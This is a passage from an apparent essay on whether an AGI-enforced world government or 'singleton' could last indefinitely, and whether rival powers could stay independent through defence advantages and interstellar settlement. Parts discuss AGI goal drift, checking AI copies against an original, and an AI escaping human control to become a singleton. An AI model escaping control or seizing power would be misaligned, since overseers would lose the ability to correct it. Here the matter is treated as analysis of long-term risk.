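This would solve Caplan's problem of succession more completely than any system of education could. It would also make revolt much harder, because machines loyal to the constitution would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers and police officers can. But the scheme depends on the builders first giving an AGI the goal they intend. If they cannot, the copies and checks will preserve some other goal.

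### Rulers who never die

MacAskill adds several developments that could make power last even without a constitution enforced by machines. The simplest is immortality. He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have some of the same effect.

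Stalin may be a poor choice of ruler to copy. The copies would share his ambition as well as his opinions, and each might want to be in charge, just as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. Shulman's groups of related emulations avoid this conflict because their members care more about the group's aims than about their own survival. Copying a ruler would therefore make a regime more stable only if the ruler would accept orders from a copy.

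Rulers could also *design their successors*. MacAskill expects the vast majority of future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. Parents or governments might be able to choose human children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported the regime, without needing to watch anyone.

MacAskill uses England's religious history to show how often rulers try to entrench their beliefs. The same history illustrates how being able to design a successor could help those beliefs last. Mary I burned Protestants and made Catholic worship compulsory. A few years later, her successor Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. If Mary had been able to choose her heir's religion, her policy might have outlived her.

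People might use similar technology on themselves. A zealot could choose to become unable to doubt a religion, or a party member could prove loyalty by making it permanent. MacAskill thinks social pressure might push many people to do this. It would make a regime's supporters more reliable, but it could also make its opponents' loyalties permanent.

The last development is *an end to technological surprise*. Once civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, no rebel could gain an advantage from a new weapon. Well before that, advanced AI might help a government predict and manage floods, droughts and diseases, and avoid the sort of blunder that has toppled many rulers.

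But a singleton would have to survive until then. MacAskill expects AGI to set off a period of very fast technological change, which could bring many surprises before it led to stability. He notes that this danger would also give rulers a strong reason to secure their power early, since widespread surveillance could help prevent both terrorism and rebellion.

### Errors, factions and drift

Even a perfectly loyal enforcer can only enforce what the constitution contains. Many mistakes in a constitution would make life worse without threatening the regime, but others would eventually end it. Suppose the founders guaranteed self-government to every settlement beyond Earth, at a time when no such settlements existed. A thousand years later, the machines enforcing the constitution might be protecting the independence of powers strong enough to challenge Earth.

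The founders could allow amendments, but that would give future generations a legal way to dissolve the union. If they allowed none, nobody could correct their mistakes. The American states could amend the Articles of Confederation only unanimously, but they soon replaced the Articles with a Constitution that needed the approval of only nine states, a change that an AGI charged with enforcing the Articles would have had to stop.

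The enforcers might also split into factions. Machines that started out identical would learn different things in different places, and two of them might interpret the same clause in incompatible ways. Each would then believe the other was breaking the constitution. In the scheme MacAskill describes, they would refer the dispute to the original AGI. That would help, but whoever controlled access to the original, or could pass off an altered copy as the original, could control the world.

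Slow drift in a singleton's goals is harder to rule out than open conflict. An AGI that kept its goals in a separate file could easily preserve them, since it could learn without changing the file. But its goals might be spread through everything it had learned, and then any learning could change them. The original would have to judge successors that knew far more than it did, in situations its builders had never imagined. It might reject useful changes or approve harmful ones because it did not understand them. These checks could prevent drift only if a less capable machine could reliably assess a more capable one.

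### Hanson's dispute with MacAskill

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to stop values from changing. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reviews *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where MacAskill warned that a group might use AGI to take over the world and impose its values for as long as civilisation lasted.

Hanson replies that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over and suppresses any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition in a stable environment makes the fittest values the most common. Only the first would produce a singleton, and it requires a power to both keep its values stable and conquer everyone else. Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither.

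Bacteria illustrate his point about conquest. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were potentially immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. He also points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it changes and "consistently rots". He doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning could not affect. He thinks a permanent takeover could happen only if a single AI improved itself extremely fast and left everyone else behind, which he considers unlikely.

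His examples show that immortality is not enough, but a singleton would lack some of the pressures behind them. Firms change their values partly because new people join and competitors force them to adapt. A world government staffed by copies would have neither newcomers nor competitors. Software that nobody alters stays the same, but it stops working well because the systems around it change. A singleton could have the same problem if it froze its original AGI while the world kept changing. If technology and society had largely stopped changing too, the frozen AGI might keep working.

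MacAskill's later essay for Forethought bases its case for lock-in on copying, checks against the original and the removal of outside disruption, as well as immortality. He also argues that one country or alliance could gain a decisive lead even if no AI leaves everyone behind within days. His case is therefore broader than the one Hanson criticised, but it does not settle whether an AGI could keep learning without changing its goals.

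Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy could cause the problem. In the book, MacAskill proposed a *long reflection*, a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity would stay safe and debate its values before doing anything irreversible. He recognised a "lock-in paradox": people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations for centuries could fix the world's values itself. If he is right, trying to keep the future open could accidentally create a lasting singleton.

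In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a world government might rot, lead civilisation to destroy itself or forbid the settlement of space, though he doubts that one built on present forms of government would last long. One that used futarchy, his system of betting markets, might last much longer. If people gave it the goal of preserving itself while keeping them happy, it might be very good at preventing rivals. But he fears that the culture under it could still drift until the population, though comfortable, shrank towards extinction. The singleton would then last as long as its people, which might not be very long.

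Finally, a singleton that was completely secure on Earth might still not last for ever. Hanson expects any power on Earth to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the problem of uncontrolled competition would return each time civilisations from different planets met.

### New rulers, same singleton

A singleton can survive a change of rulers, or even of its form of government. If a general overthrew a world parliament and took control of the whole world, there would still be a single highest authority. But if the coup failed in half the world and left two governments that could not defeat each other, the singleton would have ended.

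An institution can far outlast its individual rulers, as the Chinese empire shows. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes an analysis of the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. The reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so the average reign was about 14 years. The office of emperor survived for more than two thousand years, though some changes of dynasty broke the empire apart, sometimes for centuries.

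If regimes last *L* years on average, and a fraction *b* of the changes between them break up the world order, the average life of the order is

*L*/*b*.

With regimes that last 220 years, a singleton would last 2,200 years on average if one change of regime in ten broke it up, and 220,000 years if one in a thousand did. Arbesman's figures may therefore understate how long unity could last. Automated enforcement could also reduce *b*, because whoever seized the machines that kept order would control the whole world. But that would also make the machines much more tempting to seize.

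Whether values last is a separate question from whether rulers or a singleton last. According to *what is lock in*, Riedel starts his definition of lock-in with a singleton run by an AGI, whose values are locked in if they do not change. But a democratic singleton could last for a million years while its citizens' values changed in every generation. MacAskill points out that individual countries could also use AGI to preserve their own constitutions without any of them ruling the world. Showing that AGI makes institutions last is therefore not enough to show that a singleton would last, because the same methods would help its potential rivals last too.

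A singleton could also last for a very long time without being permanent. An average lifespan of a million years would require an annual risk of collapse about 4,500 times lower than the one Arbesman found for ancient empires. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, a million years would be only 0.2% of that time. To have a 90% chance of lasting all 500 million years, a singleton would need a constant annual risk of about one in 5 billion.

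### Permanence without AGI

Much of the case that a singleton could last for thousands of years doesn't depend on AGI, but nearly all of the case that it could last for millions does. Even a world government run entirely by people would have no foreign armies to fear, and its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or learn from. Better surveillance could help it find rebels before they organised.

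Biotechnology could partly solve the problem of succession. In a chapter passage quoted by Econlib, Caplan suggests that a totalitarian regime might defend itself by using genetic testing to exclude people with unwelcome political predispositions, since political orientation has a significant genetic component. But genes only influence people's politics, so some people who passed the test would still turn against the regime.

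Assadi thinks that stopping ageing might let leaders stay in office indefinitely, but they could still die by accident or assassination. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000 each year, a leader would last 1,000 years on average, about 70 times as long as the average Chinese emperor's reign. The regime would still have to survive a succession eventually.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. This implies that it would be much more durable than an ancient empire. Only about 1% of empires last that long on Arbesman's curve of empire lifespans, so if a world government were no more durable, Caplan's probability could not exceed about 1%, even if such a government were certain to form.

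Constitutions can also preserve values across generations without machines to enforce them. MacAskill notes that the liberal values of the American founders have survived, in modified but recognisable form, for more than 250 years, though about a third of the empires on Arbesman's curve last as long. The founders also had to rely on each generation of judges, soldiers and voters to keep choosing those values, and eleven states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861. To last a million years, a human world government would need the same kind of loyalty from tens of thousands of generations.

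## Could several powers stay independent for good?

The machines that could keep a singleton in power might instead keep several independent states in power for as long as intelligent life from Earth survives, which would make the singleton hypothesis false.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world where almost nobody would have chosen to go:

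- a world government
- *strong multilateral coordination*, in which separate powers restrain one another by agreement
- *strong defensive advantage*, which would let each power ignore its competitors without losing its territory to them

He finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if none of the three exists. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

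Suppose, for illustration, that these three probabilities are 60%, 70% and 50%. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government that could control competition might still fail to. Assadi adds that the figure should be lower if humanity might die out, or lose control to AI, before competition has its full effect. If the chance of that is 20%, the bound falls to about 17%.

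The same illustrative numbers, before that last adjustment, also show how much room the model leaves for a multipolar world.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| World government | 40% |
| Several powers that restrain one another by agreement | 18% |
| Several powers with strong defences | 21% |
| Several powers without either | 21% |

The last three rows add up to 60%, but this is not the probability that the singleton hypothesis is false, because unrestrained competition could end with one winner, and an agreement strong enough to restrain everyone could grow into a common authority. An AI that escaped human control might also become a singleton, though Assadi's model excludes that case. Only a lasting advantage for defence gives reason to expect independent powers to stay independent.

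### What could protect independence on Earth?

One possible protection is assured retaliation, which already deters attacks on nuclear-armed states. It works only while an attacker cannot find or block the forces that would strike back. A near-perfect missile defence or sensors that tracked every submarine could end that protection.

Territory might also become very easy to defend. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. For powers to stay independent permanently, defence would have to keep its advantage until nothing important was left to invent. If each new generation of weapons had a 10% chance of making conquest easy, the chance of defence holding through twenty generations would be about 12%.

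Cryptography could protect people against central control, though not against invasion. A conqueror that couldn't read private messages would have more trouble finding resistance. But encryption protects a message only between the sender's device and the receiver's. The wearable cameras and microphones that Bostrom imagines would record the words before anyone encrypted them. A mathematical breakthrough could also defeat the encryption.

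The fourth protection is a binding commitment to retaliate. A threat to retaliate is less believable if retaliating would bring no benefit after the attack. AGI systems might make the threat believable if, as some writers expect, they could bind themselves to punish an attacker and share their code to prove it. This would fail if rivals couldn't understand the code, or if an attacker could disable the system before it retaliated.

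Automatic retaliation would also make mistakes more dangerous. Suppose ten powers had such systems, and each system had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of responding to a false alarm. The chance of at least one mistaken attack within a thousand years would be about 63%.

### The hunter-gatherers nobody could reach

Assadi's historical example of a strong defensive advantage is remoteness. Before the early modern period, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere could not reach some islands. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, may have kept their way of life for this reason.

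Better ships ended that protection. The islanders had no control over shipbuilding elsewhere and could not have seen the change coming. Some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering, but they now depend on India, which governs the islands, to leave them alone.

Distance would be a more reliable defence if nobody could ever invent a faster way to cross it. As far as physicists know, nothing can travel faster than light, so powers in different star systems might have the kind of protection the Andamanese lost.

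### Distance between the stars

The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years from the sun, so a message and its reply would take more than eight years. A probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would take 21 years to get there. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a governor at one edge who asked for instructions from the other would wait about 200,000 years for a reply.

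Colonies within the solar system would have no such protection. A radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so a government on Earth could supervise a Martian colony far more closely than Britain could supervise its American colonies. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the common belief that attack has the advantage in Earth orbit a misperception that encourages an arms race.

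### Attacking a settled system

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in his November 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defence would have the advantage in a fully settled universe. He warns that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details. Rob Wiblin explains the argument in a presentation for the organisation 80,000 Hours, using the example of two civilisations that each occupy a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent.

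An attacker could use lasers, fast projectiles or an invasion fleet. A laser gives no warning, because its light arrives as soon as any news of the attack. But the beam can't change direction, so it is useful mainly against targets with predictable positions, such as planets. A projectile can steer, but it travels more slowly than light, so the defender has time to see it and push it off course.

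An invasion fleet would have to slow down at its destination. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge notes that the ships would need to carry fuel for braking, which the attacker would have to accelerate too. If the exhaust left the engines at 3% of the speed of light, a ship braking from 10% of light speed would need about 27 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived. Braking from 20% would take roughly 800 tonnes.

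*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, replies that a magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies. It also estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a gentle nudge. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of light speed would take about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, so the defender would still have a large advantage. An attacker that had harnessed a star could supply that energy, though, because the sun gives off that much in about a third of a second.

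A more serious limitation is that Millidge's argument concerns wars between galaxies. Independent powers from Earth would first live around neighbouring stars, where distance would protect them much less.

| | Nearest star (4.2 light-years) | Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from seeing a target to hitting it with a laser | 8.4 years | 5 million years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Less than 6 months | About 280,000 years |
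| Mirror width needed to focus green light on an Earth-sized target | Less than 4 km | More than 2 million km |

The warning time is the difference between the projectile's travel time and light's. The mirror widths come from the standard formula for how a beam spreads, in which the radius of the spot is

1.22*λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* is the distance and *D* is the width of the mirror.

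Defenders could make themselves harder to hit by scattering. Wiblin describes a civilisation that takes the hydrogen out of its stars and spreads it among billions of habitats that keep changing their orbits. It would also need sensors throughout its territory to catch any self-replicating machines that slipped in. A newly settled system would have none of these defences, and humanity has none now, since it lives on one planet whose position an enemy could predict far in advance. Attack could therefore be easier than defence for a long time, until the powers had spread out enough to be safe.

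Another objection in the critique is to the assumption that both sides are equally strong. A power with a thousand star systems might overwhelm a neighbour with one, even if each of its weapons took far more resources than the defence against it. These uncertainties make a confident forecast difficult. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guessed there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in most respects. That estimate seems reasonable for wars between galaxies but too high for wars between neighbouring stars.

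### When galaxies lose touch

The expansion of the universe could eventually make conquest between groups of galaxies impossible. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that in about 150 billion years, the space between neighbouring groups will be growing so fast that light can no longer cross it. Powers in different groups could then never attack, rule or even contact one another. Ord calls the time before this the "era of connection" and the time after it the "era of isolation".

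This would protect independence better than any weapon or treaty, but it would come very late compared with the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years. Ships travelling close to the speed of light could reach 99% of the accessible galaxies within 100 billion years, so a single power would have time to settle nearly all of them first. Expansion also doesn't separate galaxies that gravity holds together, so rivals within the Milky Way's group of 55 galaxies would stay within reach of one another.

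Ord's calculation assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. He accepts that this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, the groups of galaxies might never become isolated.

Long before then, a civilisation that was still expanding would have trouble governing its most distant colonies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages a new colony and its home galaxy could exchange, one after another, before expansion cut them off. If the civilisation spreads at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the share of its final territory that can exchange at least *n* messages with home is

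1 / (1 + *vn*)³.

If a civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, only 30% of its territory could ever send a message home, and only 12.5% could also receive a reply. If it spreads more slowly, more of its territory stays in contact, but it reaches fewer galaxies.

A government could not rule such a territory by sending orders. It would have to build its aims into the machines that founded each colony and rely on those aims never changing. If the aims did change, one civilisation could become many. This would not make the singleton hypothesis false, because a singleton would already have existed.

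### Hanson's race for empty stars

If no one controlled the expansion, competition among colonists might determine what they became. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who send ships, called "seeds", to "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at each oasis and then launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one belongs to whoever gets there first.

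The speed of the frontier depends on how long colonists stay at each stop as well as how fast they fly. Suppose the stops are ten light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light. Colonists who spend 20 years at each stop advance at a quarter of light speed on average, while those who spend 10 advance at a third. After 30,000 years, the colonists who make shorter stops are 2,500 light-years ahead.

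Leaving early has a cost, because a younger colony can afford fewer seeds. At the frontier, where almost every oasis is still empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *R* / (*CA*),

where *R* is the resources it has available for seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony with 1,000 units of resources, seeds that cost 1 unit each and a survival rate of 1 in 500 would found two new colonies.

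As long as *G*, the average number of seeds from each colony that survive, is above 1, some colonists could leave a little sooner and still increase in number, and their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until *G* falls to 1 at the frontier. The first settlers might have cared about art or friendship, but the colonists at the frontier would be those who put everything into speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

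Assadi gives a similar race as an example of an evolutionary future, and Bostrom cites the race in Hanson's model as a problem that a singleton could prevent. A singleton could divide up the stars before anyone left and stop colonists from taking others' stars. That would remove the assumption that drives the race, that whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

But powers that refused to join a singleton could claim the stars while the others were still negotiating. Hanson also assumes that colonists are different and independent enough for selection to work on them. Hanson (2008) later writes that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a "crucial era".

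Selection also needs many generations. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, so competition has many generations to act on. If ships flew directly from one star to distant galaxies, there would be only a few generations.

Carl Shulman makes another objection on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines a race between "Locusts", who care only about expanding, and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians could expand just as ruthlessly at first and turn to their real aims only when almost nothing was left to claim. Their ships would need to carry extra instructions, which he thinks might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

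Even that difference would eventually matter in an endless universe, but because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, and the race would end before the Locusts gained much. Hanson replied in the comments that this could work for colonists who controlled a large share of the frontier at the start, but it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building patience into a machine is a different problem from finding a patient human.

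If Shulman is right, powers with very different values could share the universe without competition making them all alike, though they would still need to be able to defend what they had claimed. Émile Torres, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations, argues in Nautilus that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. Even if Torres is right, that would not support the singleton hypothesis, which also fails if rival powers destroy one another before any of them wins.

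### Who controls the first launches?

Wiblin expects mature civilisations to keep the galaxies they settle first, so a land grab lasting a few million years could decide who owns most of the universe. The first launches might matter even more if a single power controlled them. MacAskill suggests that small, fast spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, build industry wherever they landed, and set up radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A power that sent such craft everywhere could shape distant places without sending any of its citizens there.

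A small head start could matter a great deal. If two powers send equally fast ships to the same stars, the one that launches a year earlier will reach every star first. But slightly faster ships can make up for a late start. Ships that leave a year later but travel at 90.09% of light speed instead of 90% will overtake the first ones after about 900 light-years, and most of the galaxy is farther away than that.

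A power that waited to build better ships would lose very little, since Ord estimates that each year of delay puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range. The first power to launch is therefore likely to win everything only if it can stop its rivals from launching, or if they are too far behind to build faster ships.

If defence is strong enough to keep several powers independent, it will also tend to preserve the shares they start with. MacAskill therefore counts lasting defence dominance as a form of lock-in. A permanently multipolar universe could be as hard to change as a singleton. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever is strongest when settlement begins could stay strongest indefinitely. Auctioning the stars would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a formal plan for dividing them could lock in the planners' mistakes. Owners might later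 trade or give away some stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

For the most part, plurality has to be secured before expansion into space begins, because a power that could stop everyone else from leaving Earth would already have most of what it needed to be a singleton. If it used that ability to defeat its rivals, the hypothesis would be true whatever happened in space afterwards. To stay independent, each power would need to be strong enough that no other could keep it from leaving Earth. A treaty dividing up the stars could prevent a great deal of waste and fighting, but the powers would not need one to stay independent.

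But a few successful launches would not make the powers' independence permanent. The first colonies would be small, close together and easy to find, and their founders would still be within range of one another's weapons on Earth. One power could defeat the others at home and then pursue their colonies from star to star. Its chance of doing so would shrink as the colonies multiplied and scattered, so the rivals would have to stay independent on Earth for some time, perhaps centuries, after the first ships left.
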